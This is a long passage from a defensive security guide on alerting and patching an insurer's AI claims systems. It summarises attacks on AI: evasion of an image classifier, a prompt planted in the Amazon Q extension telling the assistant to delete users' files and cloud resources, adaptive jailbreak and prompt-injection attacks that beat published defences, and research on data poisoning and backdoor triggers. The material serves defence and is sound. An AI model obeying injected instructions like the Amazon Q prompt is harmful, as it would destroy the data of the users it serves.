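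If the testers can't reproduce an attack, the team should record what they tried before it closes the case, because they may have lacked skill or time. If a check will take weeks and the possible harm is serious, the team can send an alert marked "unconfirmed" that asks for an easy precaution.

Security teams often name themselves as owners, which works for a server they run. They usually can't order claims staff to handle claims differently, so the product owner is a better choice for the classifier. A read receipt isn't acknowledgement, since it shows only that somebody opened the message. If a recipient with a task hasn't replied by the deadline, the analyst should phone them and, if that fails, try their deputy.

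### Fields and recipients

The 15 fields that Fazelnia and colleagues propose for public records of AI vulnerabilities are a useful starting point for an internal alert. They include the conditions an attack needs, which help a reader rule it out. The privacy attack in their example works only if the attacker can query the model repeatedly and see its full list of scores. A team whose service returns a single label can tell that this version of the attack won't work on it. An internal alert also needs an owner and a deadline, which none of the 15 fields gives because a public record can't assign work inside a company.

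| Field | What to write |
|---|---|
| Title and number | The consequence in plain words, and a reference for later messages |
| Status | Confirmed or not, fixed or not, and any CVE identifier |
| System | Name and version from the inventory |
| Evidence | Date of the test, attempts, successes, and the result without the attack |
| Consequence | What an attacker could gain from this system |
| Action | A task for each group of recipients |
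| Owner and deputy | Two names |
| Deadlines | One for acknowledging, one for acting |
| Handling | Who may read the alert |
| Closing | The evidence that will close it, and a review date |

Security mailing lists tend to list people who run machines and networks. For an AI system, the alert should also reach the data scientists who maintain the model, who know which other systems use a copy of it and may be about to retrain it. The product owner can restrict what the system does or withdraw it temporarily. Managers of the staff who rely on its output need to know what has become unreliable. The insurer should add its fraud investigators, who can search old claims for signs of the attack. If a supplier provides the model, that contract's manager should receive the alert too.

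The inventory already names an owner for each component, so the team can build the recipient list from it. A fixed list goes out of date whenever a data scientist changes jobs.

### An alert for the image classifier

> **Alert 2026-31: Edited photographs can pass the claims classifier**  
> **Status:** The problem is confirmed. It has no fix yet and no CVE identifier.  
> **System:** This affects version 7 of the image classifier in the claims assistant.  
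> **Evidence:** On 4 December, testers sent 50 specially altered photographs through the customer upload page. The classifier missed 22. Without the special alterations, it misses 3 of the same 50. We know of no real attack.  
> **Consequence:** We could pay for damage that never happened.  
> **Action:** Claims managers: have handlers inspect all photographs before approving payment, even if the classifier hasn't flagged them. Data scientists: pause retraining and keep all uploads. Fraud team: search claims since 1 September.  
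> **Owner:** Maria Lund, claims product owner. Deputy: Tom Okafor.  
> **Deadlines:** Acknowledge by 15:00 today, 7 December. Act by 17:00 tomorrow.  
> **Handling:** This alert is for named recipients only. Give handlers the instruction without the evidence.  
> **Closing:** We will close this alert when a repeat test meets the agreed limit. We will review it on 21 December.

The title gives the consequence because a claims manager might ignore a message about "adversarial evasion". The alert includes "No CVE identifier" so that engineers know their scanner won't find the problem, and it has its own number so that they can cite that instead of a CVE identifier.

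The evidence includes the classifier's normal result because 22 misses would mean little if the classifier usually missed 20. The alert leaves out the first test, in which 41 photographs got past it, because that attack required the insurer's private weights. The wording "We know of no real attack" is cautious because the fraud team hasn't yet searched the old claims.

"Specially altered" is deliberately vague because nobody needs to know the method to inspect a photograph. The test images and instructions stay in a case file that only the testers and data scientists can open. Handlers get an even shorter message because there may be hundreds of them, and one who was tempted to commit fraud could exploit an attack that works 44% of the time.

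The insurer can start inspecting photographs by hand tomorrow without new software. These inspections need a review date because they take up handlers' time and will miss some good forgeries. Pausing retraining keeps the classifier unchanged until the next test and stops it learning from photographs that an attacker may have altered. The fraud team needs the stored uploads for its search.

Lund is the owner because the immediate action changes how people handle claims. The decision tree for ranking warnings would probably allow 60 days to fix the weakness itself, assuming an attacker can't automate believable claims. The next-day deadline covers only the temporary measures, not the repair of the classifier. Lund and the data scientists should agree on the limit for the repeat test before anyone runs it, or they may be tempted to accept whatever result they get.

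### Signs that alerts are failing

An alert without an owner can seem to be getting handled because many people acknowledge it. Signs that nobody owns it include replies asking who is dealing with it, a team name in the owner field, and a deadline that passes without anyone asking for more time. An analyst should not send an alert until one person has agreed to own it.

People who get too many alerts start to ignore them. They acknowledge alerts late, or within seconds without reading them. The team can count how many of its last 20 alerts led to a change. If only two or three did, most of the rest should have been tickets or items in a weekly summary. Sending each alert to fewer people also helps, since an alert that is essential to a data scientist may be irrelevant to a network engineer.

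The third failure is telling too many people about an unfixed weakness. Signs include questions from people who weren't on the list, a copy of the alert in a large chat channel, and test photographs attached to an ordinary ticket. A more worrying sign is a customer upload that closely resembles a test image. Telling too few people is also a problem, because if the claims managers don't know about the weakness, their staff will keep trusting the classifier. The people who must act should get enough information to act well, which usually doesn't include how to exploit the weakness.

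### How MITRE and NIST adapt the duty to generate alerts

*SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, April 2025) lists 100 controls from NIST's catalogue that belong in an AI system's security plan. The MITRE report divides each system into environment, platform, models and data, and gives assessors interview questions with sample answers. It does not represent an official US government position.

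For SI-5, the assessor asks separately about alerts on threats to the platform, the models and the data, which goes beyond NIST's own wording. An organisation that has written alerts about servers but never about a model would have trouble answering.

However, the list of controls marks SI-5 as relevant only to the environment and the platform. An assessor who chose questions from that list would skip the two about models and data. Those questions are also nearly identical to the one about the platform, and the sample answers are mostly blanks for the organisation's sources, tools and recipients. An organisation could easily fill them in without ever having sent a useful alert, so an assessor should ask to see the last alert about a model and the replies to it.

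SAFE-AI also shows how data scientists get left out. In its model answer on system monitoring, the results go to the information system security officer, the system owner and the insider-threat group. In another answer, people compare a model's outputs with human-labelled examples, look for signs of poisoning, and alert the security office. In neither answer does anyone report back to the people who maintain the model. Elsewhere, Kressel and colleagues advise organisations to identify AI experts to help manage risk. A team can use that list of experts to fill in the recipients for SI-5.

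The report also lists control SR-8, which covers agreements about what suppliers must notify, and marks it for platforms, models and data. The insurer could use such an agreement to require the overflow model's provider to announce changes in advance, which would let it avoid at least some of the weekly surprises.

NIST is writing its own overlays, which adapt controls from the catalogue to a particular use. In January, NIST (2026) released an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI, the kind that includes the insurer's classifier. The outline gives draft text for 11 controls and lists dozens more for possible inclusion, but SI-5 is in neither group. NIST assumes that the organisation has already implemented NIST's standard controls for moderate-risk systems, which include SI-5. The organisation would therefore have a duty to issue alerts, but no advice on adapting that duty to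 AI.

The outline's closest text, on monitoring, recommends that automated tools identify poisoning and evasion attempts and alert the right people, based on priorities and thresholds the organisation sets. It doesn't specify who those people are. The outline's draft for vulnerability scanning is more specific and recommends a scan after any significant change to a model or its pipeline. A team could also repeat its attack tests after such a change.

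The outline is still only a basis for discussion. NIST planned to publish the first full drafts by the end of June 2026, the third quarter of its fiscal year, and final versions in 2027. In early December 2026, the project's web page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still offered the January outline and no later draft. NIST renamed the project on 20 October, after the president ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Older documents keep the old name, so it helps to search for both COSAiS and COSIS. NIST does not require organisations to use the overlays.

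A team can add a page to its SI-5 procedure without waiting for the final versions. The page can include models and data in the scope, list the four internal sources of findings, and name the data scientists who must receive alerts.

### What AI vendors accept as a report

A weakness in the insurer's classifier may also exist in the public model behind it, in which case other companies have it too. Software makers usually explain in a disclosure policy which reports they accept and how to send them. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the policies of 264 AI vendors drawn from product lists by the market analysts Gartner. They found no way to report a vulnerability at 96 of the vendors (36%), and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI in their policies.

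The policies that did cover AI accepted some kinds of report far more often than others.

| Subject of the report | Share that accept it |
|---|---|
| Breaches of ordinary security goals, such as access to private data | 91% |
| Model extraction | 90% |
| Adversarial examples (evasion) | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 27% |
| Hallucinations (confident false statements) | 17% |

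These percentages can't refer to all 264 vendors, since only 48 mentioned AI. They presumably describe the vendors that took a position on each subject, so the 80% for evasion represents at most 38 companies. A reporter who picks a vendor at random will most likely find no policy on evasion.

Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three groups. They call 46 "proactive" because these explain which AI reports they want. Another 115 accept reports but don't mention AI. The remaining 103, the "restrictive" group, either reject AI reports or have no reporting channel. Since 96 vendors had no channel, few of the restrictive group can have deliberately turned AI researchers away. A vendor that has never thought about AI reports may still respond to a polite email.

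Judging by these figures, a report should open with "I could read another customer's documents" before "I made your assistant ignore its rules", if both are true. The first describes a breach of confidentiality, which nearly all policies accept, while the second sounds like a jailbreak, which most exclude. A reporter should still read the vendor's current policy, because the study recorded many changes over time, and check that it permits the testing the team has in mind.

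The developer of a free image model may be a small research group with no disclosure policy. In that case, the insurer can report the finding to CERT/CC, which takes reports about any system and doesn't require the reporter's name.

### Sending one report to several organisations

Someone reporting an attack that works on models from five developers may have to fill in five different forms. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems. The longest form, for MITRE ATLAS, had 53 fields, while one of OpenAI's had seven. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations after receiving a report. After consulting 49 experts, the researchers built an open-source form, also called FLARE-AI, that produces one report for many recipients.

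The form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Answering "yes" to the last question leads to guidance on the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. The other two answers determine which questions come next. Six fields are required, and a detailed report can fill up to 30.

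FLARE-AI then generates a machine-readable file. The reporter can download it and send it privately, or have the site deliver it to recipients chosen from dozens of developers, agencies and databases. The site doesn't store the report by default. Some recipients get it through a direct connection between systems and others by email, so a developer that excludes jailbreaks can reject a jailbreak report from FLARE-AI as easily as any other.

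Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's exact version and how the reporter reached it, for example through a website or another company's product. Most of the forms compared ask only for the model's name. Recipients also want to know whether the flaw is already public, but only the CERT/CC and Google forms ask for this. The insurer should include these details even when the form doesn't ask for them, and it should replace customers' photographs with images made for the purpose.

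FLARE-AI would save time for a researcher who has found a flaw in several well-known chatbots. It is less suited to the insurer's finding, because tracing flaws from a public model to the versions that others have trained further is future work. There is no evidence yet on whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes.

Sending a report everywhere at once is also risky. Longpre and colleagues warn that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. Not storing reports on the site reduces that danger, but every additional recipient keeps a copy. It is sensible to tell the developer and one coordinator first, and to submit to public databases only once there is a fix or a workable precaution. Sending a report through FLARE-AI doesn't satisfy any legal duty, since the form isn't designed for regulators.

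### Which EU reporting duties apply

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of connected products to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products and severe incidents that affect their products' security. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) sets out the deadlines.

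| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | One month after the fuller notification |

Manufacturers file all of these through one website run by ENISA. They must choose the right national response team to receive the report, normally the one in the country where they make most decisions about product security. A report to the wrong team may be invalid. Manufacturers should identify the right team and register their representatives before they have anything to report, because the 24-hour deadline leaves little time to do it afterward.

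According to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report*, a newly discovered flaw has to be reported only if there is reliable evidence that someone has exploited it without the system owner's permission. The insurer's test therefore wouldn't count, because the insurer authorised it. A manufacturer must carry out an initial assessment as soon as possible, and it becomes "aware" once that assessment makes it reasonably certain of the event. The times in the intake log could later show that the team didn't delay the assessment to postpone the deadline.

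An insurer that only uses a classifier internally is not its manufacturer in this sense. But according to Mondaq's *24-hour Reporting Deadline Under The EU Cyber Resilience Act Now In Effect*, the Act covers mobile apps, including free ones, and remote processing that a product needs to perform one of its functions. If customers file claims through the insurer's own app and the app depends on the classifier, the classifier could fall within the Act. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. Real fraud with altered photographs might therefore have to be reported, even though the same weakness would never get a CVE identifier. The insurer's lawyers should decide in advance whether the Act applies to the classifier and to this kind of fraud. Penalties for late or missing reports can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover,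 whichever is higher.

Manufacturers must also tell affected users, as Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* points out. A team that buys AI products should therefore watch for these notices and treat them as urgent, since they concern real attacks. It can't count on them for every product, because standalone cloud services, probably including many hosted models, generally fall outside the law. The organisations that support open-source projects, which the law calls stewards, don't have to report until 11 December 2027.

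Most incident reporting under the EU's AI Act has not started yet. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. A classifier that labels damage in photographs is probably not high-risk, although the Act lists some uses in life and health insurance as high-risk. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025, but it doesn't apply to a company that only uses such a model.

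Other laws also apply, and a report under one doesn't replace a report under another. If an attack on the claims assistant exposed customers' letters, the insurer might have to notify its data-protection authority under the GDPR and its financial supervisor under DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance. Each law has its own reporting threshold and deadline. The person on duty needs a one-page list of these, with the phone number of a lawyer who answers at weekends.

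## Patching the software around a model

Once a warning has an owner and a deadline, somebody has to change the system. If the flaw is in a library, model server, gateway or agent tool, the organisation installs the supplier's corrected version, as it would for other software. This tends to take longer for AI systems, because an update may not work with the installed graphics driver or may change what the model produces.

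### From confirming exposure to closing the alert

1. Confirm exposure. Find every copy of the component, check which version each one is running, and establish who can reach it.
2. Restrict access. Block the route an attacker would use, switch off the vulnerable feature, or take the tool away from the agent. If attackers may already have got in, save the logs as well.
3. Obtain the fix. Download the exact version that the supplier's advisory names, from the place where the supplier normally publishes it, and record its hash.
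4. Test the new version on a copy of the system, including the quality of the model's output.
5. Release in stages. Send a small share of real work to the updated copy first. Keep the old version available for a day or two, but remember that going back to it also brings back the flaw.
6. Verify the running version by querying the program itself. An installation record is not enough, because a program that nobody has restarted still has the old library in memory.
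7. Close the alert. Attach the evidence, update the inventory, and decide whether to lift each restriction or keep it.

Teams under pressure often go straight to the third step, but restricting access is usually faster and may make the later steps less urgent. Under FedRAMP (2026), cloud providers may not need to fully fix a flaw once they have mitigated it enough that attackers can no longer automate the attack or reach the system from the internet. The ticket has to record the restriction because, as Tenable points out, deadlines under CISA's June directive change whenever the facts do, for example when somebody exposes a machine to the internet again.

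### Why AI software is slow to update

*Securing the AI Supply Chain*, which included a manual review of 753 developer posts, found that incompatible dependencies were among the most frequent security problems. Graphics cards are a common cause. Each build of PyTorch works with a particular version of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for doing calculations on its cards, and each CUDA version needs a sufficiently recent driver. All the models on a machine share that driver, so a fix in one library can force a team to update the driver, restart the server, and test every model on it. Engineers avoid this and keep the system stable by pinning versions, which means telling the installer to use exactly the versions that worked last time, but pinning also leaves the flaw in place.

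Containers add another delay. A container image packages a program with its own copies of the libraries it needs. Updating a library on the host machine does not change the copy inside the image, so engineers have to rebuild and redistribute every image that contains it, and an image for a model server can take up many gigabytes. If nobody has rebuilt an image for a year, the build may fail for reasons unrelated to the flaw. Rebuilding once a month lets the team find such problems before an emergency.

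Scanners usually miss code that a data scientist copied from a research project, because it has no package name or version. Someone has to search the organisation's source code for the flawed function, then correct it by hand.

The last obstacle is that an update may change a model's answers even though its weights stay the same. A new model server may have different default settings, or may split text or format conversations differently before passing them to the model. Small differences in rounding can also change a word early in an answer and so alter the rest. A product owner who resists an update for this reason has a legitimate concern, but testing the update can resolve it much sooner than waiting.

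### Which quality tests to run first

The insurer needs a fixed set of tests to run on the old and new versions of any component. The table gives a reasonable minimum for its claims assistant.

| Test | Reason to stop the release | Components that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Past claim letters, with random sampling turned off | Missing facts, wrong policy terms or a broken format | Model server, gateway, text libraries |
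| Photographs with known labels | More wrong labels than before | Model server, image libraries |
| Requests that should lead to a payment draft | Wrong amount, or no approval by a claims handler | Gateway, payment tool |
| Letters with hidden instructions | More attempts at improper payments | Model server, gateway, payment tool |
| A busy hour's worth of requests | Slow answers or exhausted memory | All |

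The team should compare the results item by item, since totals can hide a real decline. Suppose the old and new versions label the same 1,000 photographs, and the update makes 12 correct labels wrong and 2 wrong labels right. Accuracy falls by only one percentage point. But if the update had no effect on quality, each of the 14 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur only about 1.3% of the time. The team should look at those 12 photographs before going further.

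The full set of tests may take a night to run. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, an hour on the payment tests and 20 letters is enough to begin a staged release while the remaining tests run.

### CVE-2025-32434 in PyTorch

Opening a pickle file can run code, so PyTorch offers a loading option, `weights_only=True`, for people who open models they don't fully trust. BeyondMachines' *Critical remote code execution flaw reported in PyTorch Framework* explains that the option was supposed to restrict loading to simple data such as lists, dictionaries and tensors (the arrays of numbers that make up a model). PyTorch's documentation treated the option as safe, according to the advisory in OSV's *PyTorch*.

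That advisory showed that a malicious file could still run commands on the computer that loaded it, even with the option on. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434*, published on 18 April 2025, lists PyTorch 2.5.1 and all earlier versions as affected and 2.6.0 as fixed. The flaw has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

The flaw also invalidated earlier decisions. A team that had closed a warning about pickle files with the note "we load with `weights_only=True`" had to reopen it. When a team closes a ticket because of a protective setting, the ticket should name the setting so that the team can find the ticket if the setting turns out not to work.

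Checking for version 2.6.0 isn't always sufficient. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) links to a separate Debian security update from December 2025, more than seven months after the CVE record. Linux distributors often add a fix to an older version without adopting the new version number, so a scanner may flag a Debian package that is already patched. Debian's update doesn't fix a copy of PyTorch installed from PyPI inside a container.

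Version 2.6 also turned the restricted mode on by default, so some older scripts that load whole model objects stopped working. An engineer may turn the restriction off to get such a script running, which would expose the machine to the usual danger of pickle files. Ultralytics makes image-recognition software built on PyTorch. Its *Community Notice* told users to install the latest version compatible with their system, or to assess their own risk if they couldn't update. It also told all users to load weights only from official, trusted sources.

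A second remedy is to switch to the safetensors format, which stores a model's numbers with their names and shapes and contains no executable code. A program that reads safetensors files doesn't use the faulty loading code, so this remedy works even where an old graphics driver rules out PyTorch 2.6. Converting a pickle file requires opening it, so engineers should do this with a fixed version of PyTorch on an isolated machine. The program must also reject pickle files afterward, or an attacker can supply another one. Switching formats doesn't protect against poisoned weights.

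A May 2026 copy of the OpenCVE page shows an EPSS value of 1.2% and no KEV listing. CISA's decision tree would therefore allow 60 days to patch an internal training machine, or even until the next major upgrade. That is too long if its users open models uploaded by strangers. Treating such a machine as exposed shortens the deadline to 14 days, or to three if an attacker can automate every step of the attack.

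### Current deadlines in the United States, India and Britain

US civilian agencies had to start meeting the deadlines in CISA's directive on 7 December 2026, according to FedRAMP's notice. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* reports that the directive revoked two orders, BOD 19-02 and BOD 22-01, so an internal procedure that still cites either one needs to be updated.

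The deadline is three days if a flaw meets at least three of the four criteria. This shortcut, from Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on 'highest risk' vulnerabilities* (2026), is easier to remember than the full decision tree and matches all 16 rows of the table reproduced in Netzer's *Understanding and Navigating the Requirements of CISA BOD 26-04* (2026). Some summaries, including Netzer's own text, mention the three-day deadline only for flaws that meet all four criteria, which makes the rule look narrower than it is.

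Chris Butera of CISA said that at one agency only 1% of flaws needed a fix within three days, while more than 60% could wait for the next system update. CISA rejected a 24-hour limit because it wanted a deadline that agencies could meet. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalogue, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet even a three-day deadline. Mondaq's legal analysis *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and notes that the guidance doesn't address flaws without a patch or attacks that begin before a flaw enters the KEV catalogue.

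India's guidance is nominally stricter. Its national computer emergency response team, CERT-In, published the *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026). The blueprint allows 12 hours to deal with exploited flaws in internet-facing and vital systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *India's CERT-In Sets 12-Hour Patch Deadline for Exposed Flaws*. An organisation can meet that limit by containing the flaw, so it isn't directly comparable with a deadline for installing a fix. Mondaq reports that the blueprint also lacks statutory force.

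The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in 2026 that AI tools would cause a "patch wave", a rush of updates for newly discovered flaws. Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of 'wave of patches'* reports that the NCSC advised organisations to update internet-facing systems first and turn on suppliers' automatic updates where these don't interrupt service. The NCSC also referred readers to its updated vulnerability guidance. The British figures below are from the 2024 edition of that guidance, as The Stack reported them, so a UK team should check them against the current edition.

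| Body | Type of flaw or system | Time allowed | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | At least three of the four criteria | 3 days | On US civilian agencies |
| CERT-In | Exploited flaw, internet-facing or vital system | 12 hours to contain or fix | No |
| CERT-In | Critical flaw, externally exposed | 1 day | No |
| NCSC, 2024 | Internet-facing services | 5 days | No |
| NCSC, 2024 | Operating systems and applications | 1 week | No |
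| NCSC, 2024 | Internal or isolated systems | 2 weeks | No |

The NCSC's periods apply to routine updates, and it advised shortening them considerably when exploitation is widespread. CISA can also set a deadline for fixing particular flaws. DiMolfetta (2026) reported such an order for PHP, a language many websites run on, on Tuesday 27 October in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*.

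### How these deadlines compare with attackers' speed

Even 12 hours is too slow for many exploited flaws. VulnCheck found that about 32% of the flaws first seen under attack in the first half of 2025 had been attacked on or before the day their CVE records appeared. The MONAI Label attack also came before the flaw had an identifier.

Defenders often take weeks to fix vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* cites Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities in the KEV catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose to 43 days. CISA expects attackers' use of AI to further shorten the time between a patch's release and exploitation of the vulnerability it fixes.

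Both sets of figures justify restricting access before a fix is ready, but not a three-day deadline for every update, since they cover only the small minority of flaws that attackers exploited. They also explain why CISA requires some agencies to check for an intruder as well as patch, because installing a fix generally doesn't remove somebody who is already inside.

### When the update is the attack

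Installing updates quickly has its own danger, because an attacker who gets into a supplier's release process can send malicious code to every customer.

Amazon Q is an AI assistant for programmers. In July 2025, an attacker added a prompt to the source code of its extension for the code editor VS Code, instructing the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The prompt was written in ordinary English, so a scanner that looks for known malicious software could easily miss it. Amazon released it to customers in version 1.84.0 of the extension. Many editors install new versions of their extensions automatically, so a programmer could have received this one without choosing to. Amazon later said that a syntax error had prevented the code from running, and it replaced the release with version 1.85.0.

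Ultralytics had suffered a similar attack in December 2024. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* recounts how the attacker exploited a flaw in the automated process that built its Python package and published versions that secretly installed cryptocurrency miners. Developers noticed that the package on PyPI didn't match the project's public source code. Other projects that depended on the package, including the image-generation tool ComfyUI, then found mining activity in their applications. The advice to load weights only from official sources would not have helped, because the malicious package was on Ultralytics' official PyPI page.

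A waiting period protects against many such attacks, since other people often discover them first. The first malicious Ultralytics release was available for roughly 12 hours, so anyone who waited a week would never have installed it. Waiting is less effective against a well-hidden attack. A backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many Linux systems, went unnoticed for about five weeks in 2024. Security companies scan new packages as they appear, but they may not find everything, so some malicious code could go undiscovered if everybody waited. That is a good reason not to rely on waiting alone.

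For the insurer, seven days is a sensible compromise, and one rule can cover both dangers:

> A team should wait at least seven days after a new version's release before installing it. It should skip the wait if the version fixes a flaw with a three-day deadline, or a flaw that attackers are exploiting in a system they can still reach.

A flaw with a 14-day deadline normally needs no exception to the rule, because the team can test the new version in the first week and install it in the second. Restricting access may extend a three-day deadline to 14 days.

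If the team skips the wait, it should check that the supplier's advisory names the exact version, compare the package with the public source code, and first run it on an isolated machine without real keys, watching for unexpected network connections. The waiting period also has to cover the libraries a package brings with it. An image that installs "the latest version" of anything will bypass the wait whenever someone rebuilds it, so engineers should pin those versions too, or use an installer that can ignore releases newer than a set date.

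### Patching the insurer's gateway in 52 hours

The insurer has three days to fix CVE-2026-59822, an exploited flaw in the LiteLLM gateway that it opened to the internet for a contractor. This flaw gives an attacker only partial control, so it doesn't require a forensic check by itself. While confirming exposure, the analyst checks LiteLLM's older records and finds that the installed version, 1.82.0, also has the earlier flaw that lets logged-in users run commands. Attackers have exploited that flaw too, and it can give them total control, so the insurer must do a forensic check.

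The times below are invented and start at 09:00 on a Monday.

| Hour | Action |
|---|---|
| 0 | The analyst confirms the version and finds that the gateway answers from the internet. |
| 0.5 | A network engineer blocks access from the internet, and the contractor loses service. |
| 1 | Engineers copy the logs and the machine's disk. Two of them begin looking for signs of an intruder. |
| 2 | The team cancels the gateway's key for the hosted overflow model. |
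| 5 | Engineers build a new gateway on a clean machine with version 1.84.0 and a new key. |
| 7 | The new gateway passes the payment tests and 20 claim letters. The full tests run overnight. |
| 24 | One-tenth of requests go through the new gateway. |
| 28 | All requests go through it, and engineers disconnect the old machine. |
| 29 | The team checks the running version and searches for other copies of LiteLLM. |
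| 48 | The search for an intruder finds nothing. The contractor returns through a private connection. |
| 52 | The owner closes the alert. |

Blocking access within half an hour would meet even CERT-In's 12-hour limit. It also gives the insurer 14 days for CVE-2026-59822, but the older flaw keeps the deadline at three days if an attacker on the internal network could automate the attack. The insurer assumes that an attacker could, and FedRAMP requires cloud providers to assume the same unless they have evidence against it.

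The engineers copy the disk before replacing anything, because discarding the old machine would destroy the traces they need. They put the new key only on the clean machine, since an intruder who had run commands on the old one might have left a program there to steal it. From hour 2 until the new gateway takes its first requests at hour 24, the assistant can't use the overflow model. Most requests can't reach that model until hour 28, so claims staff may wait longer for summaries at busy times.

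Upgrading to version 1.84.0 fixes both flaws. If the search at hour 29 finds LiteLLM inside another department's agent toolkit, the alert stays open until that copy is safe too. If the engineers find an intruder, upgrading is not enough, and the case becomes an incident with its own reporting deadlines.

### Fixes written by AI

At the July forum on AI tools that find vulnerabilities, Chris Nims of Capital One described how the bank uses AI to write fixes. About 80% of the fixes he discussed needed no human changes, according to the CVE Program, though people still review them all. Nims also said engineers can take longer to determine whether a flaw is exploitable than to fix it. The bank releases software frequently, so finished fixes don't have to wait for a scheduled update.

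The 80% is encouraging, but it is not a success rate, because a reviewer can accept a fix that turns out to be incomplete. The forum's notes don't give the number of fixes or how many later failed. About one in five still needed changes, which is too many for a team to install them without review. Ken Williams of Broadcom warned at the same forum that AI can identify a real vulnerability and still recommend a weak repair.

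The insurer could use AI-written fixes for its own payment tool, research code that has no supplier, and scripts that stop working after a PyTorch upgrade. They are a poor way to repair LiteLLM when an official release exists, because engineers would have to reapply a private change after every update, and a scanner would keep reporting the old version number. For each fix, a reviewer should ask for a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new, and then try variations of the attack, since a fix may block only the example in the report. The AI agent that writes the fix shouldn't have permission to release it.

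## Responding when the weakness is in the model

Upgrading the LiteLLM gateway removed the faulty code, but the insurer has no such upgrade for its image classifier, which missed 22 of 50 specially altered photographs. Spring and colleagues distinguish a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which only reduces the impact. Unless a team withdraws the model, its response to an adversarial weakness is nearly always a mitigation, and someone has to decide how much of the risk to accept.

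### Why retraining is not a patch

Retraining is the closest thing to a patch, but *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* warns that it can be expensive or impossible and may make the model worse at its normal work. A defence that helps one version of a model may not help another, so the insurer would have to test each defence on `claims-summary` and `claims-letters` separately, even though both come from the same base model.

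Retraining also works best against attacks that the developers already know. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One of the defences was a language model trained to resist injected instructions. Attacks from a standard test set succeeded against it 2% of the time, and adapted attacks 96% of the time.

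The right response depends on the attack class.

| Attack class | Immediate step | Longer-term change | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Stop training and go back to an earlier model | Remove the data and retrain | Triggers that nobody knows about |
| Evasion | Have people check the most important inputs | Adversarial training and a second check of a different kind | Attacks unlike those used in training |
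| Extraction and data leakage | Limit queries and hide scores | Less detailed outputs, retraining without sensitive records | Patient attackers, copies already made |
| Prompt injection | Remove tools or require approval | Keep untrusted text away from the part that acts | False statements in the text |

### Poisoning

Somebody has tampered with the public image collection used to train the classifier's parent model. The insurer first needs to know when the parent model's developers downloaded the collection. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* tells developers to record where they got public training data, such as the web address, and the date and time they got it. The Code explains that people usually discover poisoned data after training, if at all.

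If the developers did use the altered data, they should delete it and resume training from a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) from before they used it. The insurer didn't train the parent model, so it can only ask the developers to do this, use an older release, or choose another parent. It would then have to repeat its own training on top of the replacement.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gives good reasons to avoid the shortcut of keeping a poisoned model and training it further on clean data. The researchers trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents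 made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

The number of poisoned documents therefore matters much more than their share of the data. A team that finds 90% of 3,000 poisoned documents still leaves 300, which would have been enough in these experiments. Adding clean data doesn't dilute the poison much either. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Further training on clean data slowly weakened one backdoor, at a speed that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. They did not test whether backdoors planted during pretraining survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

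After retraining, the team should test for the trigger using the study's three measures. For an image trigger such as a small yellow square, it would submit photographs with the square, without it, and with a similar mark. The first set shows whether the backdoor still works, the second whether the classifier still labels ordinary photographs correctly, and the third how specific the trigger is. If a similar mark also causes errors, the team should test more variations before it trusts the result.

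All this assumes that somebody knows the trigger. Tools for finding or disabling unknown backdoors have had mixed results:

- *Critical-CoT* (2026) trained models to spot malicious reasoning steps. For backdoors hidden in the examples in a prompt, this cut attack success from over 80% to below 1%, even with triggers absent from the defensive training. The developers of the defence ran these tests themselves.
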